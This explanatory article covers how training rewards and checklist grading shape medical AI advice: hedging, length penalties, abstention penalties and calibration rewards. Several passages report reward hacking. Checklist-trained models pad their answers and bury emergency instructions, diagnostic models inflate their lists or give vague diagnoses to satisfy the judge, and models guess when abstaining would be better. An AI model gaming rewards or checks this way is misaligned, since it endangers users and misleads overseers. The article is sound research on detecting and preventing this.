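These criteria reward commitment, since the best answer puts the urgent action first. However, a complete answer that advises calling for help only near the end scores higher than a short one that does so immediately. Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's medical assistant, DR. INFO. It mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help, so its total was −3 and its score was zero.

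### Needed and needless hedging

In another conversation, a user demands the "final cause" of a headache and refuses to give more information. One criterion gives 5 points for appropriate hedging, and another gives 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. Hedging is necessary because nobody can diagnose a headache from so little information. DR. INFO declined to diagnose the headache, listed possible causes ranging from dehydration to infection, and recommended seeing a professional. Ravichandran and colleagues gave it full marks.

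An answer can also lose points for hedging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) quotes the criteria for a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." Under one criterion, the answer must recommend care urgently enough without being "overly alarmist", and the referral should not be "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". An answer that surrounded the referral with disclaimers would probably fail this criterion. An answer can meet the other criterion either by asking about the missing facts or by giving conditional advice that covers the likely situations.

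These criteria apply to one answer at a time, so they can't show whether a model's hedges are informative. A model that hedged in every conversation would earn the points for the headache and would lose points only where another criterion penalized hedging.

### Penalties for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria that add points. OpenAI began adjusting HealthBench scores for length in its *GPT-5.5* system card, published in April 2026. It estimated the effect of length by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. Scores for answers of 2,000 characters are not adjusted, and every 500 characters beyond that lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

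The penalty is 3.92 points on the version of the test made up of especially hard conversations, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several doctors agreed on. The table shows the penalty's effect on the main version, using figures from that system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
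|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 scores highest before the adjustment and lowest after it, while GPT-6 Astra moves from last to first. OpenAI now considers HealthBench close to the limit of what it can measure in leading models and recommends the Professional version instead.

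A length penalty discourages padding, but it ignores the order of the advice. Two equally long answers lose the same number of points even if one opens with "call an ambulance" and the other ends with it. The penalty can also discourage useful explanation. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) suggest in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that graders instead judge whether repetition or irrelevant material obscures the important content. They also propose flagging safety-critical errors separately from the other scores, but nobody has yet tested their rubric.

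### When easy points replace the decision

Developers can also use checklist scores to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines what happens when the score is a weighted sum, as it is in HealthBench:

**reward = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)**

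Here *w* is the weight of each of the *m* criteria, and *s* is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward cannot go below 0 or above 1.

The weakness of this formula is *compensation*, in which easy points make up for a missed decision. One training question, from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10, or about 4% of the total, and describing whiplash or a strained neck muscle is worth 7. A model can mention whiplash without much reasoning, but deciding whether a case is urgent takes clinical judgement that it may lack. Training therefore tends to teach models to earn the easy points first.

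The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, on medical questions with checklists of this kind. They then tested it on HealthBench and measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is its score on the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is its score on the criteria in HealthBench Consensus, which cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept HealthBench Consensus out of training.

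Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. At six characters per word and 240 words per minute, a user would take about 90 seconds to reach it. If each minute of delay removed 6% of the value of the right action, that delay would remove 9%. For the baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both criteria.

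The result held in all three training runs and in a model twice the size, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. In a repeat run, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The size of the drop depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, but only 8.2 with a judge related to the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with doctors slightly less than the average doctor did on HealthBench's consensus criteria (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), and equally well on emergency referrals. Two judges that compared pairs of answers without a checklist also preferred the untrained model, in about 66% and 94% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size, but no clinicians graded these answers.

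### Testing the reward before training

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100 under the weighted sum and under two alternatives that group the criteria.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Grouped criteria with failure clauses |
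|---|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while dropping the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. If the two effects add, an answer that did both would gain 6.4 points. Deleting the advice lowered the reward no more than harmless rewording changed it, so the reward barely depended on whether the most important sentence was there.

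### Grouping the criteria

The study's fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. The car-accident checklist, for example, became four groups. Another model writes the groups, and the judge gives one verdict on each. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that removes all the group's points.

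| Group | Weight | Share of total | An answer fails if, for example, it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | 25% | makes the case sound non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% | mentions only harmless causes or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | 15% | omits scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% | uses unexplained jargon |

An answer that presents the case as non-urgent now loses 25% of the total, and extra detail about whiplash can't recover it. But the reward is still the sum of the group scores, so an answer could fail to recognise the emergency and still score 75% by passing the other three groups. Half the weight also goes to discussing possible causes, which encourages a long list of diagnoses even though the person needs one instruction.

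Grouping can also be too strict. An answer that says "go to the emergency department now" could earn nothing from the emergency group if it omits the advice not to eat or drink. Not eating or drinking matters if the person needs surgery, but it is less important than getting to hospital.

ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. This recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness but left it far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers also tested other changes to see what caused the improvement.

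| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Groups in the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
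| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Making answers shorter or giving critical criteria more weight barely improved appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria without rewriting them helped nearly as much as ProRubric. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked just as well, so the main benefit seems to come from not scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

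OpenAI's length penalty would still have shown the problem in a reported score. It would subtract 58 points at 11,700 characters, leaving the trained model below zero and the untrained model at about 21. These figures are rough because OpenAI fitted the penalty to much shorter answers. They suggest that a length penalty can detect padding in a test, even though limiting length during training did not restore good advice.

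ProRubric's answers stayed long because adding material could still earn points in another group. Training the model to imitate good example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation was the better method in this study for consultations alone, but it lowered the model's accuracy on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left that accuracy almost unchanged.

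### Completeness without quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal four months earlier. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical checklists, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel's models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the checklist, but rated the untrained model's answers better on 78.4% when they graded without it.

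The same models also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what checklists leave out. In their training data, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. A disclaimer can therefore earn points whether or not the model is uncertain.

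*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more emphasis on how the reward combines the criteria. One of its experiments suggests that both explanations are partly right. The researchers added a criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user.

| Appropriateness after training | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
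| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the missing criterion helped almost as much as grouping, and doing both helped most. But the added criterion is close to what the appropriateness test measures, so some of the gain may come from training for the test. The criterion also mainly discouraged long answers, and the judge often marked it as unmet without good reason.

Grouping criteria may also make the judge's job harder. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, with a weaker judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% during training. Across both judges and both subjects they studied, the answer met only part of a requirement with several parts in 36% of wrongly credited cases. A group of criteria that must all hold is such a requirement, so ProRubric probably needs a reliable judge.

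### Longer lists of diagnoses

Models can exploit a reward for diagnosis in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases. The model listed possible diagnoses and requested tests, then gave a more precise diagnosis once it had the results.

The researchers found that models inflated their scores in two ways. Some added rare diseases to every list in case one was right, occasionally including diseases impossible for the patient's sex. Others gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases, and the judge tended to accept these diagnoses. In the commit-or-list rule, a reward for including the right diagnosis increases *P* but does not account for *q*, the chance that a person picks it out, or for the time spent reading.

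To discourage this, the researchers subtracted points for diagnoses that contradicted the facts of the case. They also compared each diagnosis with similar diseases that doctors had considered and ruled out. A diagnosis that matched most of these diseases was too vague to count. For example, "skin tumour" could match a melanoma and all the tumours a doctor needed to distinguish from it.

They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that depended on the list's length and order. If the right diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *n*, the reward is:

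**e^(−*i*/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−*n*/τ))**

The setting τ controls how quickly the reward falls with each position down the list. At 0.8, the value used for first lists, the reward for a correct diagnosis in a list of three is 0.73 if it is first, 0.21 if second and 0.06 if third. The reward is 1 if the correct diagnosis is the only one listed.

With an all-or-nothing reward, the first lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses and contained the right one 62.4% of the time. With the new reward, which used a higher τ once test results were available, they averaged 7.39 and contained it 64.8% of the time. Although the lists were shorter, the accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. Seven diagnoses would still be far too many in an emergency.

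The new reward also has a weakness, because listing several diagnoses never has a higher expected reward than naming only the most likely one. The possible rewards for the positions on any list add up to 1, so a list's expected reward is a weighted average of its diagnoses' probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the expected reward is 0.40 for naming only the first and 0.38 for listing all three in order.

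Apart from a small bonus for requesting useful tests, the formula therefore favours a single diagnosis even when the model is very unsure. The difference is small in this example, which may be one reason the lists stayed long. A model that fully followed the incentive would give one diagnosis whether its best guess had a 40% or a 95% chance of being right, unless another part of the reward depended on its confidence.

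## Training rewards for calibrated commitment

A reward for calibrated commitment has to depend on how likely the model is to be right. Whether the reward should increase or reduce hedging depends on how models hedge now.

### Hedges and wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led replaced his name with "this chief" in the incomplete version. Two raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

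Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged answers (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. If a reader saw one right answer and one wrong one and guessed that the more hedged answer was wrong, choosing at random when they were equally hedged, the reader would be correct about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to complete questions. Only 5.7% of the guesses began by stating an assumption or mentioning the gap. The models did not hedge wrong guesses significantly more often than other wrong answers.

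On these questions, the models hedged too few of their wrong answers, and their hedges were a poor guide to which answers to doubt. The study may exaggerate this, because the researchers told the models to be concise, which could have discouraged hedging, and the raters grouped answers containing words such as "likely" with plain statements. Short factual answers also differ from health advice, where models may add too many caveats. In a separate test on safety questions, such as why not to mix bleach and ammonia, the models did not give fewer caveats to people who said they were physicians.

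### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's values include the model being truthful about its uncertainty and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

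An advisor can respect people's choices while committing to one recommendation, because people can still refuse it. A list gives little real choice to someone with thirty seconds to act and no way to compare the options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and interprets OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad choice and then letting them make it. A model can do that and still commit to one recommendation. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request if it can. In an emergency, following that advice could produce a long list.

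The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people as a failure of honesty. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the rules in OpenAI's document.

Principles like these don't specify how many points an honest "I don't know" should earn in training. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, came closer by ranking outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A reward must also set how much better each outcome is than the next. Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

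### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that this teaches models to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.10, while "I don't know" scores zero. So a developer who trains or selects models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

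The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In Sadi and colleagues' results, the models answered 31.8% of the incomplete questions correctly and 34.5% incorrectly, and asked for clarification or declined to answer the remaining 33.7%. Suppose another model gave the same answers but guessed instead of abstaining, and 10% of its extra guesses were right. Its accuracy would be 35.2%, so an ordinary accuracy leaderboard would rank it first. If a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and an abstention scored zero, the original models would average −0.03 points per question and the guesser about −0.30.

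Kalai and colleagues proposed that test instructions should include a confidence level *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. They wanted this scoring in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate test for made-up answers would not remove the incentive to guess on the others.

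Stating a penalty may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 then-leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1λ points per question, where λ is the penalty. Once λ exceeds 9, it would score higher by abstaining on every question. Newer models may respond better, but the result suggests that developers should put the penalty into training as well as the instructions.

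### The reward in Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues call their training method Reinforced Hesitation. It changes only the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning:

**right answer: +1; "I don't know": 0; wrong answer: −λ**

If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*). Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0. Rearranging gives the threshold:

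**answer when *p* > λ/(1 + λ)**

This is the action threshold from medicine, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of λ. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 4 gives 80% and a penalty of 10 gives 91%. In their scoring rule, Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it.

During training, the instructions allow the model to answer "I don't know", and a program compares each answer with the known solution. The model learns from the rewards which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong, without having to report a probability.

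### Results on puzzles, mathematics and medicine

The researchers first trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model had to work out from the islanders' statements which islanders were liars. About two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstained on easy puzzles | Abstained on hard puzzles |
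|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 15% | almost never | almost never |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50% to 83% | under 2% | 5% to 10% | 60% to 95% |
| 10 | 91% | under 1% | about 10% | over 95% |
| 20 | 95% | none | always | always |

With moderate penalties for mistakes, the model learned to abstain mainly on the puzzles it found difficult. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle, which earns zero points. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored each trained model under the other penalties. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points under the penalty of 20, so a model of the same size could learn a much better strategy than always abstaining.

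A likely reason is that a model makes many mistakes early in training. If it loses 20 points for each one, it may stop answering before it becomes accurate enough for answering to raise its score. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around the 80th training step, then fell to 10% by the 300th. A developer might prevent this by starting with a low penalty and raising it as the model improves.

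The trade-off was less favourable on harder and more realistic problems. The next table shows a four-billion-parameter model's results on 2,538 competition mathematics problems. Some figures follow from the others by subtraction or division.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost never | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | about 93% |
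| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the mistakes and lost only one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 mistakes per 100 problems but lost about 25 right answers, or about seven for each mistake avoided. The more cautious model is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

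The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a model on medical exam questions and tested it on a separate medical exam. All these tests have an answer key, and none involves a patient who needs help.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can also train the model to state how confident it is, and let somebody else decide what level of confidence is enough. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced a training method of this kind called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *k* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

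**reward = *s* − (*k* − *s*)²**

Here *s* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has these expected rewards:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Ordinary training would give this answer an expected reward of 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated, so it wouldn't encourage the model to state its confidence accurately. Under RLCR, the expected reward is *p*² when the stated confidence matches *p*, the probability that the answer is right. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

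The method would not work with some proper scoring rules. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If this penalty replaced the squared one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0. The model could then increase its reward by giving answers it knew to be wrong, which is why Damani and colleagues' proof that the method gives both accuracy and calibration requires a bounded score.

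Damani and colleagues found that RLCR substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not seen in training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their own method, Reinforced Hesitation, with a model trained in a similar way to RLCR on the mathematics problems. The two did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was high.

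Stated confidence lets users set a different threshold for each decision, a practical advantage that this comparison does not capture. A model trained with one penalty learns one threshold, but a hospital could use the same stated probabilities with a threshold of 2% for one decision and 80% for another.

### From numbers to words

People in an emergency will usually hear words such as "probably" rather than a numerical probability, and models do not always choose these words well. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but they sometimes chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. Giving them the central probability directly did not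 solve the problem.

Six of the nine models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, but the researchers also tested GPT-5.4. Their calibration score also penalised models for using only a few of the phrases, so a model could score low even if it put the phrases in the right order.

A second program can correct the wording afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that figure using earlier answers whose correctness is known, and has a model rewrite the answer to convey the adjusted figure. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 65% of the time, "it is" might become "it is probably". This method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on question-and-answer tests. However, AI models judged how confident each phrase sounded, and people can take the same phrase to mean different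 probabilities.

Training could also use a reward that makes hedges informative. OpenAI's 2024 Spec ranks the possible outcomes, and giving each one a number turns the ranking into a reward. In this invented version, a plain answer earns 1 if right and −4 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.5 or −1, and an abstention earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, hedging beats abstaining when 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or when *p* is above 67%. A plain answer beats a hedged one when *p* is above 86%. A model that learned this reward would use "might" only for answers between the two thresholds, so the word would tell the listener roughly how confident the model is.

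### When abstaining has a cost

Reinforced Hesitation gives zero points for abstaining, as if "I don't know" left the person no worse off. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but a caller beside someone who has collapsed may lose minutes finding help elsewhere. Let *a* be the cost of abstaining, on the same scale as the other rewards:

**right answer: +1; abstention: −*a*; wrong answer: −λ**

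Answering is now better when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) > −*a*. Adding λ to both sides gives *p*(1 + λ) > λ − *a*, so the threshold becomes:

**answer when *p* > (λ − *a*)/(1 + λ)**

The table uses a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer.

| Cost of abstaining, *a* | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0% |

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct recommendation and −4 for a wrong one, and the advisor's best recommendation is 60% likely to be right. Its expected reward is 0.6 − 4 × 0.4, or −1. If the reward for abstaining is 0, the advisor should abstain. If it is −2, the advisor should give the recommendation, because leaving the person without advice is worse. If abstaining is penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, the advisor should always give its best recommendation.

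The penalty for abstaining, *a*, can also be negative. If "I don't know" leads the person to a doctor who can help in time, it might be worth half as much as a right answer. Then *a* is −0.5 and the threshold rises to 90%. Asking the user a question is a temporary abstention and usually warrants a smaller penalty than a refusal. Sadi and colleagues recommend scoring requests for clarification as a separate outcome, which would let developers penalize questions and refusals differently.

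When a model abstains, the system can try again before responding to the user. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each logic puzzle to their most cautious model first, then to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained. This answered 88.1% of the puzzles correctly, with an average of 2.2 attempts. Retrying the model trained with a penalty of 1 whenever it abstained raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Another attempt delays the answer little if it takes a second, but much more if it means waiting for a human expert.

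### A price for each option

A reward can also determine how many options a model lists. Suppose exactly one of four actions is right, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and lists the most likely first. A developer could score the list in several ways using *P*, the chance that it contains the right action, and *n*, the number of options on it.

If a reward gives full credit whenever the list includes the correct option, its expected value is *P*, the probability that the list includes it. Adding an option can never lower *P*, so this reward favours the longest list.

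*Credit divided by length* has an expected reward of *P*/*n*, the average probability of the listed options. It has the same weakness as the reward for pathology diagnoses, because a list never has a higher expected reward than the most likely option alone, however unsure the model is.

*A cost for each extra option* avoids both problems. The first option is free and each further one costs *c*:

**expected reward = *P* − *c*(*n* − 1)**

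Adding an option raises *P* by that option's probability and costs *c*, so the model should include every extra option whose probability exceeds *c*.

| Options listed | Full credit | Divided by length | *c* = 0.30 | *c* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | **0.60** | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.35 | **0.79** |
| 4 | **1.00** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

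The highest reward in each column is in bold. With a penalty of 0.30 per option, the model should name one action. With a penalty of 0.08, it should list three, because the third action's probability (0.10) exceeds the penalty and the fourth's (0.05) does not. If the top action had a probability of 0.95, the model should name it alone at either penalty. Prediction sets also grow with uncertainty, but a coverage target sets their length, regardless of how much work each option gives the reader.

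The commit-or-list rule suggests how to set *c*. A list is worth *Pq* − *D*/*V* to the person, where *q* is the chance that they pick the right action if it is listed and *D*/*V* is the share of value lost to delay. For a list of two, the reward *P* − *c* equals that value when *c* = *P*(1 − *q*) + *D*/*V*. With the example's *P* of 0.85, *c* is 0.255 for a novice with a *q* of 0.70 if delay loses no value, and 0.30 if it loses 4.5%. For an expert with a *q* of 0.90 and no loss from delay, *c* is 0.085.

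If a list without the right action loses λ points, each extra option also reduces the chance of that penalty, so the model should include any option whose probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + λ), where *c* is the deduction for each option. With λ at 4 and *c* at 0.30, this threshold is 0.06, and the best answer changes from one option to three. A developer who raises the penalty to make a model more careful could instead make it list options defensively. To prevent this, *c* has to rise with λ, since a person who picks the wrong item from a list suffers the same harm as one who follows a wrong recommendation.

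The formulas that penalize abstaining and listing extra options are untested illustrations. Models might exploit them, for example by packing three actions into one sentence that a judge counts as a single option. If a developer added both formulas to a long checklist of criteria, easy points on the other criteria could outweigh them.

### Trust in confident wording

An objection to training models to commit is that people trust confident language too much. If so, a model that hedges less will cause more harm each time it is wrong.

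Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the wording of an AI's reply affects whether people rely on it. They showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, on hedged replies less often, and on plain statements such as "The answer is" more often. Removing words like "definitely" would therefore not solve the problem of overreliance.

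The researchers multiplied these reliance rates by how often models are wrong when they sound sure. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 11.3% of its strongly worded English answers, and participants relied on 66.3% of such answers, so about 7.5% of these answers would mislead someone. The equivalent figure for Japanese was 11.7%. Models hedged more in Japanese, but participants were more willing to rely on hedged Japanese answers.

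These figures only partly support the objection. The error rates came from exam questions, while the reliance rates came from trivia. Participants also never saw the answer itself, so they could not reject one that looked wrong. Relying on a source that is right 89% of the time can be sensible when checking takes time. Over-reliance means following wrong answers when one could have done better alone, which the study did not measure.

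The objection is strongest against training that changes only the wording. A penalty for mistakes also changes how often the model is wrong. Without a penalty, the trained model was wrong on 11.4% of the mathematics problems. If people relied on 65% of its answers, they would accept a mistake on 7.4% of the problems. With a penalty of 1, the model was wrong on 6.25%, so even people who accepted every answer would accept fewer mistakes. This comparison combines two unrelated experiments, but it shows that trusting a model more does not have to cause more harm.

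The participants' response to hedges is also a reason to keep informative ones, because hedges can prompt people to look for evidence against the advice.

### Setting λ, *a* and *c*

Someone has to choose the numbers in all these rewards. A single λ penalizes every mistake equally, which can produce bad advice even from a well-calibrated model. The person with a sudden headache and a stiff neck had a 30% chance of needing emergency care. If a recommendation counts as right only when it matches what the person turns out to need, "rest at home" is right 70% of the time and "get emergency care" 30% of the time. With a λ of 4, both are below the 80% threshold, so the model scores best by abstaining. But if missing an emergency is as bad as 49 unnecessary trips, as assumed earlier, sending the person to hospital has an expected harm of 0.7 trips, and resting at home 14.7. The reward therefore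 needs different penalties for different mistakes.

People also disagree about how bad mistakes are. The two groups of health students who considered switching a patient's HIV drugs arrived at thresholds of 24.3% and 45.6%. The formula *t*/(1 − *t*) converts these to penalties of 0.32 and 0.84, so one group considered an unnecessary switch more than twice as harmful, relative to the benefit of a needed one, as the other did.

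The right numbers also change from one conversation to the next. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with the penalty stated in its instructions. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained separately for each penalty. A developer could instead train several models, or apply different thresholds to one model's stated confidence. Using different thresholds requires better calibration than the triage models described earlier had.

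How much an extra option burdens a reader depends on the reader's skill and time, which the advisor has to infer from a few messages. Models do not yet seem to adapt much to such clues. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, answers were about 45% longer for people who introduced themselves as a patient, a physician or a researcher than for anonymous users.

The judge's errors limit how high the penalty λ for a wrong answer can be. If the judge marks a share *e* of right answers as wrong, a model that is certain of its answer has an expected reward of (1 − *e*) − λ*e*, which is negative when λ is above (1 − *e*)/*e*. If abstaining earns zero reward and the judge makes this mistake 5% of the time, any penalty above 19 makes it best to abstain on every question. A penalty of 49 would require a judge that wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of right answers. Programs can grade mathematics that reliably,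 but doctors often disagree about what someone with an urgent symptom should do.
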